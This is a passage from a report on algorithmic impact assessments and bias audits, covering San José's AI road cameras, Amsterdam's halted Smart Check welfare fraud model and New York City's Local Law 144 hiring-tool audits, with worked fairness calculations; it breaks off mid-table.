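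It is also unclear how much the city scaled back what the cameras detect. The City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (September 2025) still listed lived-in vehicles among the objects the cameras were trained to recognize, though this may describe only the first phase. Some people also worried that the trash detector would mistake encampments for trash. Removing tents from the detection list doesn't prevent that error, which could send a cleaning crew to somebody's belongings.

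The second phase began with a $260,000 grant from the Toyota Mobility Foundation and a new round of consultation. Arias, of US Ignite, a nonprofit that advises the city, describes a survey, a stall at a street festival and two webinars in February 2025 for groups such as bicycle clubs. The project team responded by paying more attention to bike lanes. Arias also credits residents with the decision to blur faces, but the city's protocol already included blurring by April 2024.

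Survey respondents accepted the technology on the one condition that humans oversee it. Yet a diagram caption in the same article describes a future system in which nobody needs to verify what the AI detects. Consultation had helped cyclists get a service they wanted, but it had not yet secured human oversight.

The city is preparing a wider consultation on what the cameras should look for. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes*, written by a fellow in the mayor's office, warns that the city's complaint records show where people report problems, which may not be where the problems are. Residents at one event asked for earlier detection of uneven sidewalks and overgrown vegetation.

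### 107 assessments inside one company

In 2021 the streaming company introduced central requirements for teams that build algorithms. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analysed 107 assessments that followed and eight interviews with engineers, product leaders and the liaisons who supported them. The paper doesn't name the company, which offers music and podcasts in more than 180 countries.

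Each team answered more than two dozen questions about its recommendation, personalisation or subscription system. These included whether the team had measured unequal outcomes for listeners or creators, what the realistic worst case was, what the team had changed, and what it would want an outside auditor to examine. A trained representative reviewed the answers and drew up a plan of work to address the problems.

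Staff could see causes of harm that outsiders would struggle to find. One model compiled an artist's work into a collection only if the artist had a minimum number of tracks. An artist with fewer tracks would at most notice that they had no collection. Popularity-based rankings made it harder for newcomers to be heard and earn money. Errors in payment or fraud checks could cut off genuine subscribers, and recommendations could be less relevant in new markets where the company had little data.

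But staff identified these harms without directly involving the people who might have suffered them. Ashar and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such involvement to later research. An engineer can explain why small artists rank low without knowing how the lost income affects them or whether they consider another problem more important.

The teams ran into three groups of obstacles, one of which concerned methods. They were unsure how to test a model for fairness and whether poor performance in a region came from unrepresentative data. Some systems had to assemble content within a tenth of a second, which limited the analysis a team could run. Teams also lacked baselines for comparing results and thresholds for acting on them. They asked for bias monitoring that the assessment form could not provide, with dashboards broken down by group and an alert when a measure crossed an agreed limit.

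Infrastructure caused trouble because reorganisations had left teams in charge of old systems that few people understood. Systems also fed data to one another, so a team might trace unfair recommendations to a model that another team owned. Even insiders therefore often had little influence over when, or whether, the other team fixed the problem.

Teams were also short of time and engineers for the recommended tests. They found it hard to prioritise problems they had identified themselves over other product work until the company made responsibility a priority across the organisation. Being told that the assessments were the right thing to do didn't always motivate people, especially when they saw the process as overhead. Clear, achievable tasks and recognition from managers worked better.

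Ashar and colleagues report that the assessments led to formal projects that improved recommendations and search, reduced the data some systems used, and added safeguards against unintentionally amplifying content. The link between assessment and change is more direct than in San José, because these projects arose from the assessments themselves. However, the researchers helped run the programme, and they don't report how many of the 107 assessments changed a product or by how much. Teams' lists of remedies included both finished work and plans. The researchers also didn't compare assessed systems with unassessed ones, and it remains unknown whether fewer artists or listeners were harmed.

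### What the form itself contributes

The company's teams had training and a liaison as well as a form, so their experience can't show how much the form contributed. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, came closer to isolating the form's effect in an 80-minute university class. They randomly assigned 38 students to teams of three or four, where each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Every team considered an imaginary AI that could hold realistic video conversations. Half the teams assessed it as a general-purpose product, and the other half as a tool for screening job candidates.

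Each team completed one of three templates, from the Canadian government, the US government's Chief Information Officers Council or Microsoft. The students answered the same questions individually before and after doing so.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about generative AI (out of 5) | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Excitement about generative AI (out of 5) | 4.11 | 3.94 |
| Responsibility of machine learning experts (average rating) | 4.24 | 4.50 |

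Half the students also changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. After the exercise, some raised effects on people who would never use the product, such as job losses, which nobody had listed before. More students than before suggested remedies as well as naming problems.

The study provides weak evidence that the templates caused these shifts. No group discussed the product without a template, and 80 minutes of talking about risks might have raised participants' concern even without one. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and describe the numbers as suggestive.

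The differences between templates are more informative. Five students who used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping among their main concerns afterwards, and no student with another form did. Several who used the US government's form worried about children, and only that form had a question about people under 18. The numbers are small, with an average of about 13 students per template, but the new concerns closely matched the questions. Whoever writes the form therefore has considerable influence over which harms the assessors see. Students playing the user representative could only imagine what users want, and many company assessments have the same limitation.

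Students with the general-purpose product had particular trouble because parts of each form assumed a known use. This was most noticeable with Canada's questionnaire. One student who used it wanted to see which answers would lower the score. That feature would be as useful to a team avoiding requirements as to one improving its design.

### Who should assess, and at what cost

Sessions with residents require money and, above all, time. Data & Society advises organisers to budget for interpreters, childcare, food, gift cards for participants and a fee for each community organisation. These direct costs are probably modest compared with a grant of $260,000. A city that consulted six groups would need twelve sessions, or up to 18 hours of meetings, plus weeks to recruit participants and analyse what they said. Amsterdam, which had a council of welfare recipients, could skip some of the recruiting.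 Young and Kneese regard the delay as worthwhile in itself because it gives officials time to reflect and exposes them to public concerns, though a product manager with a launch date would consider it overhead.

Staff who assess their own company's systems are already on the payroll, but assessments take up their time, and the streaming teams were short of engineers. Assessment by staff also works less well for an organisation that buys its software, because its staff face the same deadlines as the streaming teams but can't rewrite the model. For *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), the Future of Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, consulted more than 60 companies. They typically took four steps: starting an assessment, gathering information about the model, weighing risks and benefits, and testing ways to manage the risks. Many had difficulty getting the information they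 needed from outside developers, and often they couldn't tell whether they had reduced a risk to an acceptable level. The companies were willing to discuss their practice, and many were members of the forum, so the average company may well be further behind.

A sensible approach would have residents decide which harms the assessment must cover and staff trace and fix the causes, but none of these cases tested it. Residents would need to be involved early, because those who first hear of a system during a pilot can object to its purpose only after the city has invested in it. Data & Society recommends involving them while officials are still defining the problem, and again before they question vendors. The approach would also need a senior official who has to answer the residents' findings, since in San José the pressure to answer came from a newspaper.

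San José officials told Young and Kneese that an assessment conducted in public, or published earlier, could have addressed some of the concerns in the Guardian's article. Young and Kneese now favour open hearings, with separate sessions for the people most at risk, and suggest that assessors brief journalists. They recognise that this could make it harder for assessors to gain access. Assessors usually need the owner's permission to see an unfinished system, and an owner who expects the findings to appear in a newspaper may not grant it again.

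## Amsterdam's staged test of a welfare fraud model

Amsterdam gave journalists access to a system it was still building. In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked the city for the code and documents behind Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city provided them immediately. It later ran the reporters' tests on applicants' records and returned the totals, which the reporters analysed in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Such evidence is scarce; according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, researchers have independently evaluated comparatively few of the AI systems that agencies use in employment and welfare.

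### A model to replace the first screening

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to the investigations department. Investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home, and the applicant may have to wait for money in the meantime. In Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said that investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, and that the city may then have "wrongly harassed people".

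The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual inputs. They gave it 15 features of each application, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, but left out gender, nationality, age and postcode, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to learn which features tended to occur in applications that deserved investigation, and it flagged any new application that scored above 0.56. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a university lab that the city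 consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group in past cases, the model could learn those mistakes as facts about the group.

According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide, so a flag alone would not reject anyone. The city completed several impact assessments, including one on data protection and one on human rights. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

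The Participation Council, which represented people on welfare, opposed the project. City staff first presented the plan to this committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others in autumn 2021. Its comments led the developers to use fewer variables and to drop age. But the members were still opposed after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they wrote that the project affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate. Like the San José residents who feared fines for people living in vans, they objected to the system's purpose.

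### The test without consequences

In May 2022 the city ran the first model on real applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications to see which flags were right, and their findings did not affect the applicants.

The model was biased against migrants and men. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. In the same month, City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warned that bias often arises when a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender to make decisions. Smart Check used neither, so removing sensitive variables was not enough to prevent bias.

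The city also measured how often its caseworkers wrongly flagged each group, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the other direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

Lighthouse Reports published the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on several of the measures defined earlier. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

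| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged) | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Implied base rate | 47% | 60% |
| Implied false negative rate | 56% | 41% |

Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applications that were correct. For Dutch applicants this is 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or 53%, so the base rate of applications that warranted investigation is 47%. For non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68 ÷ 43.88, or 40%, so the base rate is 60%. The false negative rate is the share of applications warranting investigation that the model failed to flag. The model correctly flagged 34.58 − 13.70 = 20.88% of all Dutch applicants, but 47% warranted investigation, so it missed 56% of those it should have flagged.

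Dutch and non-Dutch applicants could each use correct figures from the same model and data to argue that it treated them worse. The false positive rate was higher for non-Dutch applicants: the model flagged 44% of those whose applications were in order, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants. But 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants.

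The city judged the model by its false positive share because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable people. But equal false positive shares would put non-Dutch applicants with correct applications at greater risk, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applications were correct. If 14% of each group were wrongly flagged, the risk to a person with a correct application would be 14 ÷ 53, or 26%, for a Dutch applicant and 14 ÷ 40, or 35%, for a non-Dutch one.

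*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice of measure on what happens after a flag. It suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that only leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where an error locks up someone who would not have offended. A welfare investigation is officially a second look, but it can include a home visit and weeks without money. That is a good argument for giving the false positive rate more weight than Amsterdam did.

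### What the incompatibility theorem says

The same dispute had already arisen in the United States over COMPAS, a tool for estimating whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score meant about the same probability of reoffending for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the error gap followed from this equal probability, because the two groups reoffended at different rates. In the data, which covered 6,150 defendants in one Florida county, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

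Her proof rests on an equation that holds for any group and any yes-or-no prediction. In the terms used here:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate)] × (1 − false negative rate)

In the equation, the base rate times (1 − false negative rate) is the share of the group that the model rightly flags. The false discovery rate determines the number of wrong flags for each right one, and multiplying by that number gives the share wrongly flagged. Dividing this by the share of applications that are correct gives the false positive rate.

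Suppose a model has a false discovery rate of one third and a false negative rate of 50% for both of Amsterdam's groups. With base rates of 47% and 60%, its false positive rate must be 22.2% for Dutch applicants and 37.5% for non-Dutch applicants. The developers could lower the non-Dutch rate to 22.2% without changing the false discovery rate, but the model would then catch only 30% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, compared with 50% of the Dutch ones.

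When base rates differ between groups, a model that makes both right and wrong flags cannot have equal false positive rates, false negative rates and false discovery rates across them. The usual shorthand for this condition, unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, is slightly too broad. A model that missed half the investigation-worthy applications in each group but never made a wrong flag would be imperfect and still equal on all three measures, though no real welfare model is likely to avoid wrong flags entirely.

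The theorem rules out only exact equality. Narrowing the gap on one measure need not widen it on another, although Lighthouse Reports calls that trade-off mathematically guaranteed. A hypothetical, more accurate model could catch 80% of investigation-worthy applications in both groups, with false positive rates of 10% for Dutch and 15% for non-Dutch applicants. Its false discovery rates would be about 12% and 11%. Compared with Amsterdam's first model, the gap would fall from 18 points to 5 in false positive rates, from 6 points to about 1 in false discovery rates, and from 15 points to zero in false negative rates.

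Exact equality is also a stricter standard than most agencies need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) found that many models come close to parity on all three measures if small differences are allowed, even when base rates differ moderately. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) improved several fairness measures at once by adjusting the outputs of finished models, with little loss of performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which the conflict between measures was often smaller than the theorem suggests. Such improvement is still not easy and may require better data or a better model, whereas Amsterdam tried to correct the model it had.

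### Reweighting the training data

The developers knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if they could not remove the bias. They used reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others in training. They gave cases worth investigating more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if the applicant had a non-Western one. They did the reverse for cases that had turned out to be in order.

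In an invented set of 100 Western and 100 non-Western files, 50 of the Western files and 60 of the non-Western files deserved investigation. A developer could weight those 50 files by 1.10 and those 60 by about 0.92, then weight the 50 correct Western files by 0.90 and the 40 correct non-Western files by 1.125. Each group then counts as 55 files that deserved investigation and 45 that did not. Because the weighted data has no link between nationality and deserving investigation, a model trained on it is less likely to treat a feature common among non-Western applicants as a warning sign. The model doesn't need nationality as an input, since it is used only to set the weights.

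Reweighting almost eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, took the results as permission to continue.

But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Men remained more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting made this worse. The city did not notice because its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a model that treats migrants fairly on average can still be unfair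 to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing one characteristic at a time won't reveal this kind of bias.

### The live pilot

City council members learned of the project in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than consulting it. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports puts it between June and August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot, and its flags now had consequences.

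The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also failed at its main purpose. It increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and it was about as likely as a caseworker to pick an application that deserved investigation.

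That comparison with caseworkers is weaker than it looks. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same cases. If so, any comparison would have to use the caseworkers' earlier record.

De Koning and some of his colleagues wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but conceded that they could not be certain it did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

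### Why the bias may have reversed

Nobody has established the cause. The training data are an obvious possible cause, because they came only from people the city had already investigated. More than half of those cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. If 7% of ordinary applicants deserved investigation and the first model kept the error rates it had for Dutch applicants, it would correctly flag about 31 of every 1,000 applications and wrongly flag about 240. About 89% of its flags would be wrong, up from 40%.

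This mismatch helps explain why the pilot flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess to a threshold that was too low, and thinks the city could easily have raised it. But a lower base rate doesn't explain the reversal. In the example above, a model with equal false positive shares of 14% still had a higher false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants. If nearly everyone's application is in order, the false positive share is almost the same as the false positive rate, so the gap should have reopened against non-Dutch applicants, but it opened against Dutch ones. Either the applicants in the pilot must also have differed from the earlier ones in some other way, or the errors must have changed.

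Chance may account for some of the gap between women and men. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, or about 98 women against 80 men. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance in roughly one pilot in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, a 22% gap would arise by chance in only about one in thirty. A pilot of this size can therefore reveal a large bias but may leave a moderate one in doubt, and results for smaller groups, such as migrant mothers, would be even less certain.

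Drift is also possible, since more than a year passed between the last application in the first test and the pilot. The applicants or their reasons for applying could have changed in that time.

The apparent bias may also have come from the staff who decided which flags were wrong. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals, and caseworkers had shown the same pattern before Smart Check existed. This may be a coincidence, but if staff cleared women's flagged files more readily than men's, the model would appear biased against women even if it had flagged both for equally good reasons.

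The available data can't settle these questions. European data protection law barred the city from handing over individual records, so the reporters sent code for the city to run and received totals for eight characteristics. They had to trust the city to run the code honestly, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same.

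### Two readings of the decision to stop

Supporters can say staging worked. The first test revealed one bias before it could hurt anyone, the pilot revealed another after nearly 1,600 applications, and the city stopped within months. Two other Dutch systems did far more damage. In one, the national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) says a discriminatory algorithm helped cause the scandal, but the tax authority's harsh treatment of suspected fraud also did much of the harm.

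Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021, according to *rotterdam risk score*, a web page about the system. Its model, like Amsterdam's, learned from past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* found that it ranked people partly by their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and picked out single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Government answers to parliament, published by the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2021), quote the city's defence that the algorithm only estimated the risk of fraud and did not detect it. Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, also only estimated risk, but Amsterdam checked whose risk it overestimated.

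De Zwart reads the case differently. He thinks the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still went ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop more than a year before the pilot, when stopping would have cost less and no applicant had yet been investigated because of a flag. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, says the council objected partly because the system might discriminate. De Zwart would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

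Dutch equal treatment law gives some support to the council's argument about proportion. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains that a neutral rule may put a protected group at a particular disadvantage only if it has a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. She concludes that fairness metrics and technical fixes are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination, because much depends on how selection affects people and whether they can get a wrong decision corrected. A model that finds no more errors than caseworkers do would probably be hard to justify as necessary, whatever its error rates.

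The pilot did not prove the council right on every point. Its members would have had the same objection to a model that passed, and no test of error rates could have settled whether screening every applicant was acceptable. The staged tests gave officials answers to their own questions, which were about bias and accuracy. The council raised its question early enough, but it could only advise, and the officials it advised were running the project. Two months after the pilot ended, the city abolished the council. The decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) does not mention Smart Check. It cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and it promises a new arrangement.

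A month before the pilot ended, Amsterdam's mayor and aldermen replied to the local audit office in *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). They agreed that high-risk algorithms should come to them for approval. They also agreed with the auditors that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm.

After the city stopped Smart Check, caseworkers went back to screening applicants themselves, with the bias against women and Dutch nationals that the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, sees the return to the old process as a decision in itself, and one that avoided the problem. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always said so. It is unknown whether applicants are better off without the model, because the city never ran both methods on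 enough of the same cases.

Amsterdam later planned to examine the human process. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter from Groot Wassink to the city council, describes a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Those checks could supply the base rate that Smart Check's developers could not get from past investigations. The city has also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

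## New York City's yearly bias audits of hiring tools

Amsterdam's officials chose to measure their model's bias to help them decide whether to use it, whereas New York City requires private employers to have their hiring software measured. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use certain hiring software only if an independent auditor has compared its results across groups within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The timing of audits depends only on the date, so a new version of the model doesn't require an earlier one.

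### What an employer has to do

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to give candidates a score, rank, category or recommendation. It applies at any stage of hiring or promotion, including choosing whom to interview, but it doesn't cover programs that search a database for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't applied yet. The job must be based at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one.

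The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which the city's 2023 rules define narrowly. It does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way. Suppose two employers buy the same ranking program. The first gives the ranking 50% of the weight and splits the rest between an interview and references, so it needs an audit. The second gives the ranking and the interview 40% each and references 20%. Even if the program ranks the same applicants last, the second employer doesn't need an audit, because the ranking doesn't outweigh the interview.

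For software that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For software that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. The auditor calculates 23 ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and category. Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability.

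The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the software, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, does not approve auditors. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer remains responsible for ensuring that an audit has taken place. Auditors therefore still depend on the industry for business, as Selbst expected independent assessors would.

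Employers must publish a summary of the latest audit on their websites, with the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each group, and the date they began using the software. At least ten business days before using the software, they must also tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications it will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process or an accommodation, but the rules don't require the employer to offer another process.

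The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but note that the law is unclear on whether the city should count violations by system, applicant or job posting.

Local Law 144 sets no passing score, and DCWP tells employers that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit shows. The rules include a sample audit of an invented program that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58 and Asian women 0.33. Both are far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, but an employer who published these figures could keep using the program under Local Law 144. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, so a rejected applicant could use the same figures to support a lawsuit.

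### Why a missing audit proves nothing

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search for the documents it requires. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

Those percentages can't be read as a compliance rate of one in twenty, because an employer with no audit on its website may not be breaking the law. It may not use such software, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply to the software it uses. It may be waiting for an auditor, or may never have heard of the law. It may have sent its notices by email, or put the audit on a page where the students didn't look. It may also have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. An outsider cannot tell which of these employers are breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null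 compliance", meaning that the absence of a public audit is evidence neither of compliance nor of a violation.

The uncertainty comes mainly from letting employers judge for themselves how much weight they give the software. In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, a lawyer named White recalls that several clients put their audits aside once the final rules had narrowed the definition. The clients said humans were involved enough in their decisions to take the software outside the law. They may have been right, since the rules exempt software given the same weight as other factors. But nobody outside those companies can check how recruiters use a ranking when they have 500 applications to read.

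Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. A low impact ratio could help the plaintiff in a discrimination case, which Wright and colleagues say can cost much more than the maximum fine under Local Law 144. An employer with a good result risks less by publishing it. Published audits therefore probably show better results than is typical of the software in use, so studies of them may understate bias.

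The law may have discouraged some employers from using the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that around 25 companies had filed audits by that September, and that some employers were avoiding the tools even though the city had brought no enforcement actions. It is hard to tell whether this helped their applicants. No law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters, so a candidate who avoids the software cannot compare it with those recruiters.

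### What the published audits contain

Six researchers, two of them from the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Because the city has no central collection, they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one kind of job as one audit. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten, while an industry survey suggested that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap is another case of null compliance.

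In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier study, in which 96% of 386 reported ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. If 4% of all ratios fell below 0.8 at random, an audit with the full 23 ratios would have about a 61% chance of containing at least one, so the 53% doesn't mean that half the tools discriminate.

Small groups make low ratios more likely. In another of the city's sample audits, a program selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women, usually the two largest groups in an audit. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool favoured a white group over a non-white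 one by more than the four-fifths rule allows, and the rest showed no clear pattern. Some of these gaps may well reflect bias, but the summaries rarely include enough information to distinguish bias from chance.

Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. The rules require auditors to divide by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. One auditor, for instance, seems to have excluded groups that made up less than 2% of the data when choosing the comparison group, then reported a ratio for a small group with a higher rate. For two tools, one of which detected plagiarism, a high selection rate was unfavorable, as it is when benefit claims are flagged.

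The scoring rate has a more basic weakness, because employers seldom use the median as their cutoff. Suppose a program scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 15 from the first group and 5 from the second, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps across the whole range of scores and explaining the thresholds employers use.

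### Test data, shared results and missing years

Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The researchers could not identify the data source for the remaining 9%. The city has set no standards for test data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function in Python. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so this method would make even a badly biased tool look fair. Another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

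Audits based on real records did not always describe the employer that published them. Several employers may pool their data for a single audit, and an employer using the tool for the first time may rely entirely on other companies' records. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports with identical results for tools from the vendor HireVue. They think these reports probably drew on the same analyses. That can be legal, but an applicant to one of these companies can't learn from such a report how that company treats people like them.

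Repeating the audit every year should at least show whether a tool is getting better or worse. Of the 25 reports the researchers found from 2023, only 13 had a matching report from 2024. Not all of the other 12 are violations. An employer may have stopped using the tool, and one that commissioned its audit in December 2023 had until December 2024, after the search had ended, to renew it. Even so, about half is a low rate for a law that relies mainly on repeated audits.

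The 13 pairs were difficult to compare. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the year before, while others mixed old and new records. Reports often lacked a version number, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because of the tool, the applicants or the choice of data. Employers and auditors also tended to post the new audit at the old web address, overwriting the previous one. The law allows this because it requires only the latest summary, but overwriting erases the record needed to detect drift. The researchers had to save permanent copies themselves, and one report disappeared before they had saved it.

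Some companies presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed", even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

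### How missing demographic data changes the ratio

Applicants can leave questions about race and sex blank, and many do. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than provided it. Auditors leave applicants with missing information out of the ratios and report only how many there were.

Suppose 100 applicants say they belong to one group, and the software selects 40 of them. The most selected group has a selection rate of 0.50, so the published impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.80. Another 50 applicants have not stated their group. If all 50 belong to the first group and the software rejected them all, that group's true rate is 40 ÷ 150, or 0.27. If the software selected them all, it is 90 ÷ 150, or 0.60. The ratio could therefore range from 0.53 to 1.20. At 1.20, the first group would be the most selected, and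 the other group would have a ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or 0.83.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range for each published ratio in this way, holding the other groups' rates fixed:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

They found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, if the first group made up 40% of the known applicants, it would also make up 20 of the 50 unknown ones.

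| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor leaves them out | 0.40 | 0.80 |
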